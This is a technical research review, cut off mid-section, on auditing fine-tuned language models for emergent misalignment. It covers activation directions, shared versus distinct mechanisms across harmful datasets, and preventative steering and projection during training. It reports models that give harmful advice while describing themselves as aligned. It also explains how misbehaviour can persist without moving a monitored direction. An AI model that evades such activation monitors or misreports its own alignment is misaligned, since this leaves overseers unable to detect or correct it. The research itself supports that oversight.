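Earlier research on toxicity shows that unchanged weights can also be misleading. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred text and lowers that of a rejected one. Here, the preferred text was a non-toxic continuation of a sentence, and the rejected text was a toxic continuation of the same sentence. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

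They looked for the cause in the model's feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. Such a block adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the residual stream:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i \phi(\mathbf{k}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Here **x** is the incoming activation, **k**ᵢ determines how strongly neuron *i* responds to it, **v**ᵢ is the vector that the neuron writes, and φ is a nonlinear function that largely suppresses negative inputs. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose **v**ᵢ promoted insults and swear words. DPO left these vectors almost unchanged, but small changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in **x** that activated these neurons less. The later layers still responded to a given activation in the same way but received a different one, which is the reverse of fine-tune D.

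Lee and colleagues then reversed the effect by multiplying **k**ᵢ by ten for just seven toxic neurons, which made them respond more strongly to the same input. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, with no loss of fluency. This edit is almost purely an increase in gain. The most toxic neurons they list are in layers 12 to 19. If the seven they rescaled are also in those layers, a projection at layer 10 on fixed text would be identical before and after the edit, even though toxicity more than doubled.

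Later work revised the explanation of what DPO does. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set the toxic neurons in four original models to the average activations those neurons had after DPO. If DPO reduced toxicity only by making these neurons less active, this should have reproduced most of the fall in toxicity. Changing the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity reproduced 24% of the fall in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B and about 3% or less in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

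Most of the effect came from small changes spread over the feed-forward neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of the neurons moved the output away from toxicity and the rest moved it towards toxicity, for a net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, according to whether they wrote towards or against the toxicity direction and whether their activation was positive or negative before DPO. Patching all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 medium and Mistral-7B, about 85% as much in Llama-3.1-8B, and about 94% as much in Gemma-2-2B.

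DPO therefore changed the projection along the toxicity direction, and these experiments are not cases of an unchanged representation. But the net change was negligible in roughly the first ten layers and grew with depth, so an auditor who measured only an early layer could have found little or no change in the projection here too.

Measuring at the last layer brings a different problem, because a direction there may largely track the words the model is about to write. Yang and colleagues built their toxicity directions from final-layer activations, and when they translated these directions into tokens, most of the top results were swear words. A fine-tuned model that gives dangerous medical advice in polite language might show no change along such a direction. An auditor who measures late layers should therefore build the direction there from answers like those the judge flagged.

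## Whether different fine-tunes misbehave by one mechanism or several

An auditor derives her trait direction from particular system prompts or from a model trained on a particular harmful dataset. If all harmful fine-tunes misbehave through the same internal mechanism, a direction found from one of them should also detect misbehaviour in the others. If each dataset creates its own mechanism, she should expect some models to behave badly without any change in their projections onto her direction, because it captures a different mechanism.

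Fine-tunes can also share part of a mechanism. Two models could misbehave on different kinds of prompt but write the same direction into the residual stream. Or they could write different directions that later layers turn into similar answers. Researchers have tested different parts of the process from prompt to answer, which explains some of their disagreement.

### Evidence for a shared mechanism

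The most direct test is to take a direction from one fine-tune and remove it from another. Researchers did this with two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B. One was trained on bad medical advice with nine rank-1 LoRA adapters, and the other on reckless advice about extreme sports with 336 adapters of higher rank. Removing a single direction taken from the medical model cut the sports model's misaligned rate from 20.2% to 4.5%. Removing a single direction from the medical model itself cut its rate from 11.25% to 1%.

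This is good evidence that the two models relied on something in common, although both were trained on bad advice written in ordinary prose. The medical model also had parts that seemed specific to medicine. The researchers used the strengths of its nine adapters to classify its answers. Two adapters provided almost all the signal for telling medical misaligned answers from non-medical ones, while six others helped separate misaligned from aligned answers on other subjects. The classifiers were only 60% to 69% accurate, but the result suggests that a single fine-tune can combine a general mechanism with a narrow one.

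Nadaf compared whole activation shifts instead of directions built from answers. He took three published fine-tunes of the same 14-billion-parameter model, trained on medical, financial and sports advice, and removed a common component from their shifts. The remaining shifts had an alignment of 0.90, ranging from 0.84 to 0.94 across the 24 layers he measured. Random adapters of matched size had an alignment of 0.11.

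Random adapters are a weak comparison because they lack the changes that any real training causes. As described earlier, models trained on insecure and secure code both moved back towards the base model, with cosines of −0.75 and −0.775 along that axis. Even if the rest of their shifts were unrelated, the two shifts would have a cosine of about 0.58 (0.75 × 0.775), although only one model was misaligned. Removing a common component is meant to correct for this, but in Nadaf's data the alignment was 0.90 with or without that step. Fine-tuning on *good* medical, financial and sports advice would show how much of the 0.90 is due to the harmful answers.

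Nadaf also found that training on one subject affected another. Financial training raised the log-probability margin on medical prompts by 51 nats, and medical training raised the margin on financial prompts by 11. These gains are hard to interpret because harmless training also raises such measures. In a related experiment, a mixture of bad data from four domains raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128 nats, and a benign mixture of the same size raised it by 115.

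Nadaf also tested the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read identical answers after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. From the differences in activation, he built a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, including code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random ones. But subspaces for writing style overlapped by 0.80, so high overlap may only mean that the instructions were much the same in every domain.

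When Nadaf removed this kind of subspace from an already misaligned model during generation, misalignment fell by 36% (95% interval 17% to 52%), while removing a random subspace had almost no effect. A subspace found in advance therefore accounted for about a third of the misbehaviour. The rest may have come from other mechanisms, or removing the subspace at only three layers may have been too weak to stop it.

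### Shared attention heads

Similar directions could still come from different computations. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for common attention heads, the units in each layer that carry information from one token to another. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the medical, financial and sports datasets, and traced the heads in four steps:

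1. Build a misalignment direction for each model from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers.
2. Run the original model on a prompt, but replace one head's output with the fine-tuned model's output for that head.
3. Measure how much closer this brings the activation at layer 23 to the misalignment direction.
4. Repeat for all 368 heads in earlier layers and rank them.

Three heads appeared in the top five for every model. If each top five were chosen at random, the expected number of heads in all three lists would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001. However, some heads may respond strongly to almost any fine-tuning, so this calculation exaggerates how surprising the overlap is.

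Haseeb and Tahir then replaced each fine-tuned model's own top five heads with the original model's versions and generated answers with the result. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned rate, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
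| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly contributed to misbehaviour in the financial and sports models. In the medical model, replacing them lowered the rate by only 10.6 percentage points more than replacing random heads did, and more than half of the misalignment remained. Two of the five heads in each set were not common to all three models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the shared ones.

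Haseeb and Tahir tested the three shared heads alone by copying their outputs from one fine-tune into another and measuring the second model's preference for misaligned answers. The copied outputs restored between 59% (medical to financial) and 119% (sports to medical) of the effect of the second model's own heads, so the heads were at least partly interchangeable.

The experiment used only nine test prompts, one training run per dataset and no code data. The medical model wrote all the answer pairs, so the three directions may agree partly because they reflect the same differences in wording. Replacing the medical model's five heads in a benign medical fine-tune hardly changed the benign model's preference, which is somewhat reassuring. Ranking the benign model's own heads would be a better check because it would show whether the same three heads rank highest after harmless training.

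### Evidence for several mechanisms

Drake and Eberstadt compared misalignment directions from four datasets in Qwen2.5-32B, using whitened cosines.

| Pair of datasets | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|
| Code and medical | 0.27 |
| Medical and financial | 0.12 |
| Code and sports | 0.11 |
| Medical and sports | 0.10 |
| Financial and sports | 0.04 |
| Code and financial | 0.03 |

All six similarities were higher than those with an unrelated sentiment direction, so the directions had something in common. But even the highest was far below the ceiling of 0.75 to 0.84 between training seeds. The training method does not explain the pattern, because the highest similarity was between the code direction, which came from a LoRA model, and the medical advice direction, which came from full fine-tuning. Two directions that both came from full fine-tuning had one of the lowest similarities.

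Removing directions gave a similar result. Removing the medical model's own direction roughly halved its misaligned rate, but removing the code direction did not remove the behaviour, even though code was the closest of the other three datasets to the medical one by whitened cosine.

The weight changes also seemed to differ in complexity. Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest parts of the update from full fine-tuning on medical advice. Misalignment returned gradually as they kept more of the update, approaching its full level only at the highest ranks they tried, up to 256. LoRA on insecure code, by contrast, caused the most misalignment at rank 1. This suggests that the medical model's misbehaviour depended on many small changes and the code model's on a few, but the comparison mixes two datasets with two training methods.

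*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports that a misalignment direction from one fine-tune failed to transfer to another. After training on bad medical advice, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct had a misaligned rate of 4.48%. Removing this model's own misalignment direction at layer 32 lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing a direction taken from a second fine-tune of Olmo, trained on insecure code, raised it to 15.28%.

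An auditor who assumed that one misalignment direction fitted every model would have made the medical model much worse by removing the code direction. It is unclear why. The code direction may have overlapped with something that limited the medical model's misbehaviour, or removing any direction with a large component at that layer may have done similar damage. The comparison did not include a random direction to separate these explanations.

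### Three clusters of steering vectors

A draft from 2025 goes furthest in arguing for separate mechanisms. It compares six steering vectors from fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and sorts them into three clusters of two:

| Cluster | Cosine within the cluster |
|---|---|
| Bad medical advice, and a replication by another researcher | 0.853 |
| Risky financial advice and extreme sports | 0.746 |
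| Profane but otherwise helpful answers, and malicious data | 0.412 |

The medical vector had a cosine of −0.235 with the profanity vector and −0.081 with the malicious one. The average medical vector was about 100 degrees from the average vector of the profane and malicious pair.

Six vectors are too few to establish three kinds of misalignment. Each cluster has only two members, and the two in the medical cluster come from models trained for the same kind of misbehaviour. The draft also contradicts itself. Its introduction describes a dominant shared component that explains 60% to 80% of the similarity structure, but its conclusion argues for independent mechanisms with no shared core.

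The steering results also make it unlikely that the mechanisms are fully independent. The profanity and malicious vectors were 57% to 64% effective on models trained on bad advice, although the medical vectors were nearly perpendicular to them. Transfer in the other direction was only 12% to 15% effective. Different laboratories trained the two groups of models, so either the kind of data or the training procedure could explain the difference.

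### Harmful behaviour and self-assessment

Models that cause similar harm can also describe themselves very differently. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six harmful datasets. They asked each model 350 questions ten times each and counted the questions that received at least one clearly harmful answer. They also asked each model whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one.

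| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports and medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the first row "coherent-persona" models because their self-descriptions match their behaviour. The other three are "inverted-persona" models, which give harmful answers but identify as aligned. A second task, in which models chose between their own earlier answer and an invented alternative, supports the division. The financial model picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time, while the insecure-code model picked its harmful answers only 14% of the time and its harmless ones 97% of the time.

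The division also appeared in Llama-3.1-70B, though less sharply, and it was incomplete in Qwen too. On a self-assessment scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the inverted-persona models scored 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. The two groups also made similar errors when predicting how harmful a judge would find their answers.

In each of six models, Weckauff and colleagues built one direction from harmful and harmless answers and another from the model's assessments of itself as misaligned or aligned. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in every model. An "evil" direction built from system prompts might capture some of how a model describes itself as well as how it behaves. If so, the projection onto it could rise less in an inverted-persona model than in a coherent one that does as much harm. This might explain a flat projection, but it remains a hypothesis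 because Weckauff and colleagues did not test persona vectors.

The harm directions did not divide the models in the same way. Among the coherent-persona models, the cosine similarities between these directions were 0.65 to 0.81, but the medical model's direction also had similarities of 0.70 to 0.72 with those of the legal and security models. Classifiers trained to recognise one model's harmful answers from its activations did better than chance on every other model. Models that describe themselves differently can therefore represent harm similarly. This result favours a partly shared mechanism for the behaviour, but a classifier can succeed by using information that the model does not use to choose its answers.

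### Raw and whitened similarity

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure similarity. Drake and Eberstadt's financial and sports directions had a raw cosine of 0.57 but a whitened cosine of 0.04.

Most of the high similarities reported in other work are raw cosines, which whitening might reduce considerably. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* notes that directions found in earlier work from different advice datasets mostly had cosines above 0.8, and its own medical and financial directions in Olmo had an average cosine of 0.77.

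The raw cosine still matters for interventions. Ablation and steering act on unwhitened activations, so ablating the sports direction in the financial model removes everything that lies along it, including any part that whitening would discount. A whitened cosine of 0.04 is good evidence that the two directions have little specific similarity, but it doesn't show that intervening on one direction would fail to suppress the other model's misbehaviour. Drake and Eberstadt's cross-dataset ablation used code and medical directions, so it doesn't show what would happen with the sports and financial ones.

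### Code, advice and data format

The strongest evidence for a shared mechanism comes from advice datasets, and the clearest failures of transfer involve code. Code differs from advice in both subject and format. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* separates subject from format by rewriting the same content as code. For example, a question about blood donation becomes a request for a function that checks whether someone is eligible, and the bad advice becomes the function's faulty rules. The paper also rewrites a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

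| Directions compared | Model | Mean cosine over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and the same content as code | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.46 |
| Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | Qwen2.5-32B | −0.12 |
| Financial advice and insecure code | Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.18 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.04 |

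Fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced a direction closer to the one from odd musical tastes than to the one from the same medical content written as code, so format had a large effect on the direction. Format also affected behaviour. Code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average as advice versions.

However, code and advice do not divide cleanly. Drake and Eberstadt found that code and medical advice were the most similar pair, while in Olmo they were unrelated, but the two comparisons used different models, training methods and measures of similarity. Weckauff and colleagues' legal and security datasets also consisted of advice, yet models trained on them described themselves as aligned, as the insecure-code model did.

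The kind of task may matter more than whether the data contain code. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment carried over well from one subject to another when the task stayed the same. For example, a model trained on harmful tutoring misbehaved more than a model trained on harmful critiques when both tutored in other subjects. When the task changed, misalignment fell sharply, even when the subjects were similar. An auditor might therefore need separate directions for separate tasks, even if one direction covers many subjects.

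Nadaf's experiments with mixed training data suggest the same conclusion. He compared training one model on two domains with adding the weight updates from separate models trained on each domain. Training on financial and sports advice together raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 6 nats more than adding the updates did, while the two pairs that included code showed no extra gain. This could mean that advice datasets reinforce a common mechanism that code uses less. But the evidence is weak, because in the four-domain version the extra gain became a loss when he also counted the change in aligned answers.

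Different datasets can also lead to misbehaviour on different prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The researchers grouped the prompts into bins and reported the result from the best layer for each model. Both choices can make the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts.

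Two fine-tunes that misbehave on different prompts may still share a mechanism, because the same direction could become active on whichever prompts resemble each model's training data. In a rank-1 LoRA adapter, for example, one vector determines how strongly the adapter responds to an activation and another determines what it writes. Two fine-tunes could differ in the first vector and share the second. The auditor should therefore compare models on prompts close to each one's training data as well as on a common set. Otherwise, she may mistake a difference in which prompts trigger the misbehaviour for a difference in mechanism.

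### Model size and common shifts

The head-sharing result comes from a model with 3 billion parameters, the 0.90 alignment and the successful cross-dataset ablation from models with 14 billion, and the failed ablations from models with 32 billion. This pattern might suggest that larger models have room for more separate mechanisms.

Data type explains these results better than model size. Both failed ablations used a code direction on a medical model, while all the successful tests in smaller models used advice data. At 32 billion parameters, advice datasets still produced raw cosines of 0.65 to 0.81 in the models trained by Weckauff and colleagues. Size does limit which comparisons are possible, because LoRA on insecure code rarely made Qwen models with 7 or 14 billion parameters misaligned. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 24% of answers misaligned at 7 billion parameters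 and 22% at 32 billion.

Removing what fine-tunes have in common can also change the conclusion, depending on what a researcher removes. The 2025 draft projects out the average of its six vectors and treats changes of sign in the remaining similarities as evidence of distinct mechanisms. But some negative values are unavoidable. If **r**₁ to **r**ₖ are the vectors left over after removing their average direction, they sum to zero, so

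$$0 = \Big\lVert\sum_i \mathbf{r}_i\Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert\mathbf{r}_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}\mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{r}_j$$

If subtracting the mean of *K* vectors from each one leaves vectors of equal length, their average pairwise cosine must be −1/(*K* − 1), which is −0.2 for six vectors and −0.5 for three. This holds however similar the original vectors were. Researchers who want to remove generic effects of training should estimate them from benign fine-tunes, which are not part of the comparison.

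### Similar directions and similar effects

Two directions can point in very different ways and still have the same effect. Suppose each contains a shared part **c**, which later layers respond to, and a separate part that has no effect on the answer:

$$\mathbf{u}_1 = \sqrt{\rho}\,\mathbf{c} + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\mathbf{n}_1, \qquad \mathbf{u}_2 = \sqrt{\rho}\,\mathbf{c} + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\mathbf{n}_2$$

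If **c**, **n**₁ and **n**₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, the cosine between **u**₁ and **u**₂ is ρ. Adding either **u**₁ or **u**₂ to a model adds the same amount of **c**, so both steer equally well even when ρ is 0.1.

Ablating **u**₁ in the second model gives a different result. If fine-tuning moved that model along **u**₂, its shift has a component of only ρ along **u**₁, and ablation removes only a fraction ρ of the shift's **c** part. With ρ = 0.1, 90% of the harmful change would remain, even though both models misbehave through the shared part **c**.

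A small common mechanism is therefore compatible with both successful steering between nearly perpendicular vectors, as in the 2025 draft, and a failed cross-dataset ablation. It also fits the successful ablation in Qwen2.5-14B, because directions from advice datasets had high raw cosines in that model. It does not fit the Olmo result, where the medical and code directions had a cosine of about −0.04. That cosine predicts almost no effect from ablation, but the misaligned rate more than tripled. Either the code direction affected something else in that model, or the later layers were too nonlinear for this simple account.

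High similarity between two directions does not prove that the fine-tunes share a mechanism either. Directions with a cosine of 0.9 are still about 26 degrees apart, and later layers may respond mainly to the difference between them. Researchers need to intervene on the model to find out whether the mechanism is the same.

### An experiment that could decide

The most useful experiment would train the same models on many harmful datasets, build a direction for each dataset, and remove every direction from every model. For a direction from dataset *i* and a model trained on dataset *j*, the effect relative to the model's own direction is

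$$T_{ij} = \frac{L_j - L_j^{(-i)}}{L_j - L_j^{(-j)}}$$

Here *L*ⱼ is the model's log-odds of a misaligned answer, and the superscript shows which direction the researcher has removed. *T* is 1 if removing the other dataset's direction lowers the log-odds as much as removing the model's own, 0 if it has no effect, and negative if it raises them. In Olmo, removing the medical model's own direction lowered the log-odds by 1.27 and removing the code direction raised them by 1.35, so *T* was about −1.1.

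The practical maximum for *T* would be its value for a direction from a second model trained on the same dataset, since even those directions are not identical. If *T* between different datasets came close to that maximum, the fine-tunes would share whatever their directions act on. Values near those for random directions would favour separate mechanisms, though the problem with small shared parts would still apply. If *T* were high among advice datasets and among code datasets but low between the two groups, there would be at least two mechanisms.

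To catch small shared parts, the researchers should then leave out each dataset in turn, build a subspace from the directions of all the others, and remove that subspace from the model trained on the omitted dataset. A subspace built from many datasets can capture a common part that any single direction mostly misses. The control should be a random subspace that removes as much of the activation as the real one. Nadaf's random control matched the number of dimensions but not the amount removed, which could make a real subspace look more specific than it is.

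Much of the material already exists. Domingues and colleagues list 41 datasets that earlier work has reported to cause emergent misalignment, and nearly all of those they used have matched benign controls. Training on these controls would show which similarities any fine-tuning produces. Researchers should write some of the content as both advice and code, to separate the effect of subject from that of format, and repeat the experiment at several model sizes with several seeds. They should also match the length of the answers, since Rao and colleagues found that a difference in length could create a false effect.

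The test with one dataset left out also matches the auditor's situation, because she has to choose her direction before she sees the new fine-tune. For each left-out model, the researchers could record both the projection onto the subspace and the effect of removing that subspace. If both were large for almost every dataset, a flat projection would be good evidence that a new model did not use the common mechanism. If they were large only for datasets in a familiar format, the auditor would need to know the training data's format before she could interpret a flat projection. If they were usually small, she would have to build a new direction from each fine-tuned model's own answers, which is possible only after the model has started to misbehave.

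## Fine-tuning while the trait direction is suppressed

A projection may also be flat because the developers trained the model to keep it flat. They may have used a known trait direction during fine-tuning to stop the model from acquiring the trait. When this works, the model behaves well and the projection stays low. But the projection can also stay low if the model learns the unwanted behaviour in another way. The auditor therefore needs to know whether training used her direction or one close to it.

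### How the methods differ

Developers can add the trait vector to the activations during training, subtract it, project it out, penalise movement along it, or restrict the weight updates. These similar-sounding methods push training towards very different weight changes.

Let *p* be the movement along the direction that the weights learn, and *x* the movement that later layers receive during training, including anything the developer adds or removes. Suppose the loss on the training data is lowest when *x* equals some value *t*:

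$$L = \frac{k}{2}(x - t)^2$$

Without intervention, *x* = *p*, so the model learns *p* = *t*. If the developer adds α units along the direction, *x* = *p* + α, and the model only has to learn *p* = *t* − α. The last column of the table uses *t* = 4, α = 4 and a penalty weight of λ = 3*k*.

| During training | *x* | Learned movement *p* | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | *p* | *t* | 4 |
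| Add the vector | *p* + α | *t* − α | 0 |
| Subtract the vector | *p* − α | *t* + α | 8 |
| Project out the direction | constant | the loss gives no push either way | unknown |
| Penalise movement, (λ/2)*p*² | *p* | *kt*/(*k* + λ) | 1 |
| Restrict some weight updates | *p* | up to *t*, if other weights can supply it | 0 to 4 |

Developers normally stop the intervention before they use the model, so the auditor measures *p*. Adding the vector and penalising movement both leave *p* near zero, but for different reasons. The added vector already supplies what the training data reward, so the model has little left to learn. Under a penalty, *x* stays below *t*, and the data continue to reward the behaviour. A real model can then lower its loss by strengthening one of thousands of other directions, as in fine-tune B of the toy model. The same can happen when developers project out the direction.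 A flat projection is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour if developers penalised movement or projected out the direction than if they added the vector.

### Adding the vector

Chen and colleagues call this method preventative steering. In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) applied it to teaching models new facts and looked for side effects when the training data were harmless.

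Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that earlier tests of the method checked general ability but not safety. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination, at steering strengths from 0 to 3. They also measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Without steering, fine-tuning raised trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%.

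| Model | Trait | Trait score at strength 3 | HarmBench compliance, strength 0 | HarmBench compliance, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

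Most of these models still had a high trait score after training with the strongest steering. The vector may have been too weak to supply everything that training rewarded, and if so, the final projection should still be clearly positive. Alternatively, the models may have learned the trait through other features, and the projection could be flat. Tang and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results fit either explanation. Each result also comes from a single training run.

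The hallucination vector changed compliance with harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. Part of this change may have been a restoration of refusal, which the hallucination data had weakened. For any one model and trait, general knowledge scores varied by at most 2.1 points, so a developer who tested only ability would have missed the change in safety.

Inoculation prompting has a similar effect but uses text. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour or gives a legitimate reason for it, then leaves the instruction out when using the model. Drake and Eberstadt presented insecure code as a requested security exercise while training their 32-billion-parameter instruct model with LoRA. The misaligned rate fell from 4.75% to 0.0%, and movement along the misalignment direction fell close to zero. The projection and the behaviour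 therefore agree, at least on ordinary prompts. As with the educational code described earlier, cues from the inoculating text might still bring out the misbehaviour, so the auditor should repeat both measurements with that text present.

### Subtracting the vector

In one experiment, subtracting a harmful direction during training doubled the rate of misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice, with three random seeds. Without steering, an average of 24.2% of answers were misaligned. When they subtracted the misalignment direction throughout training, the average rose to 49.7%, with an increase of between 23 and 27 percentage points in every seed. Subtracting random vectors of the same length gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%, so the increase was specific to the misalignment direction. The increase also grew with subtraction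 strength. In the first seed, the rate rose from 24.0% without steering to 37.8% at half strength and 51.2% at full strength.

They explain the reversal as compensation. Subtracting the vector makes the training data harder to fit, so the optimiser moves the model further towards misalignment. Once the subtraction stops, nothing offsets this extra movement. This matches the third row of the table of methods, where the learned movement is *t* + α.

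If this explanation is right, the steered models should have a *larger* projection onto the auditor's direction than the unsteered one, and the auditor would see the problem clearly. But the optimiser may instead have compensated by strengthening other features, which could leave the projection flat. Drake and Eberstadt did not report the final projections, so the reversal is good evidence that subtraction can backfire but not that behaviour can change without movement along the direction.

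They also tried the opposite, adding the direction while training on insecure code, and found no more broad misalignment than when they added a random vector. They take this to mean that pushing a model along the direction during training can't by itself produce the behaviour. But the same result would be expected from preventative steering, in which the model learns less of a shift along the direction because the added vector already supplies it. The test also used only one seed, and there was little misalignment to change because insecure code hardly affects models of this size.

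### Projecting out the direction

Projecting out a direction is ablation applied during training. The best-known version is concept ablation fine-tuning, by Casademunt and colleagues (2025). They find candidate directions with a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variation. They project the chosen directions out during training, then test the model without the projection. Drake and Eberstadt report that, with directions from principal component analysis, this cut misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. Nadaf notes that the method is less practical because finding the directions requires a completed misaligned fine-tune.

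Drake and Eberstadt projected out only their misalignment direction while training the 32-billion-parameter instruct model on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA. The misalignment rate was 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they projected out a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of its coherent code answers, compared with 10.4% for the random-direction control. Projecting out one direction therefore prevented much of the broad misalignment but left most of the narrow behaviour, although this result also comes from a single run.

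Nadaf removed more when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, projecting out a subspace of up to four dimensions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. The projection applied to every token throughout training. It also removed the same components from the gradients passing back to earlier layers, so training could not push those layers to write into the subspace at these points. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing.

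| Removed during training | Misaligned rate | Bad advice within the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Random subspace | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| Persona subspace | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The result held over three seeds and at every checkpoint Nadaf tested. The rate was still 0.0% when he first took out the subspace's overlap with a direction for the model's ordinary assistant character, and average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3 in the main experiment. Both findings are evidence against the possibility that removing the subspace worked by damaging that character. The random subspace is again a weak control, because Nadaf did not match the amount of activation it removed.

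The last column of the table shows a serious problem for the method. Nadaf had required the narrow behaviour to stay within five percentage points of its normal level, but it disappeared completely. He scored both behaviours on the same alignment scale, so the two measurements are not independent, and anything that improves all answers will lower both. He leaves open whether the projection removed a mechanism for misalignment or the model's ability to represent a bad character at all.

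The model may also have learned to give bad advice only when the subspace is missing from its activations, since that was the condition during training. Switching the projection off would then restore the old behaviour without undoing what the model had learned. An auditor could check this by testing the finished model with the projection still on.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that removing a direction works when the harm in the training data is hidden, as in insecure code, and can backfire when the harm is open, as in bad medical advice. However, they projected the direction out for insecure code and subtracted it for medical advice. Nadaf trained on openly harmful financial advice, and projection still prevented the misalignment. The choice of operation is therefore a simpler explanation than the kind of data, although the experiments also differed in model size, training method and the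 number of dimensions removed.

### Restricting and editing the weights

A developer could leave the activations alone and stop the weights from writing along the direction. Nadaf tried this with the same subspace. He used LoRA to train only the matrices through which attention heads and feed-forward blocks write to the residual stream. In the LoRA correction *BA*, the factor *B* determines what the update writes, so he filtered its gradient at every step:

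$$\nabla B \leftarrow (\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{U}\mathbf{U}^{\top})\,\nabla B$$

Here the columns of **U** are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace from all three layers. The misaligned rate was 26.6% with the filter and 26.7% without it. When Nadaf reversed the filter, so that the weights could change *only* within the subspace, the rate was 11.5%. Writing directly into the subspace could therefore cause some misalignment, but was not necessary for it.

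The filter probably fails because it blocks only one route to the subspace. An update can write along another direction, and the unchanged weights of later layers then turn this into movement along the blocked one. The rank-1 adapter described earlier may have worked similarly, since its vector was almost perpendicular to the misalignment direction at its own layer. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model trained with such a filter has a flat projection.

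Nadaf had slightly more success when he used weights instead of activations to choose which directions to block. He took the eight directions that best summarised what three published misaligned models had learned to write, and stopped a new fine-tune from writing along them. The log-probability margin ended 0.54 nats lower than after ordinary training, compared with 0.15 nats when he blocked random directions. The judged misaligned rate hardly changed, at 20.9% against 22.6%. The constraint also made the model much worse at playing a bad character on request.

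Interventions after training reduced misalignment less than projection during training did. Projecting the persona subspace out of an already misaligned model cut misalignment by only 36%. Subtracting the persona component from the weight change produced by fine-tuning did not reduce broad misalignment in any of three models. That component made up only 0.3% of the change.

In another test, Nadaf removed the subspace from the matrices that write to the residual stream, then extracted the structure again from the edited model. About 97% of it lay inside the subspace he had tried to remove. The edit had failed to stop the model from representing the trait along the old direction, so the trait had not moved to a new one. The auditor's original direction would still be worth measuring in such a model.

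He also injected the structure into the edited model at increasing doses. The misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model, and from there it grew about 1.2 times as fast. If the edit had removed the disposition, bringing the misalignment back should have taken a larger dose.

### When other features take over

The clearest evidence that a model can learn around a block comes from *BLOCK-EM*, whose researchers penalised 20 sparse autoencoder features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had chosen features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. Some of these features rise when a model becomes misaligned (the set *K*⁺) and others fall (*K*⁻). The penalty applies only to changes in the harmful direction:

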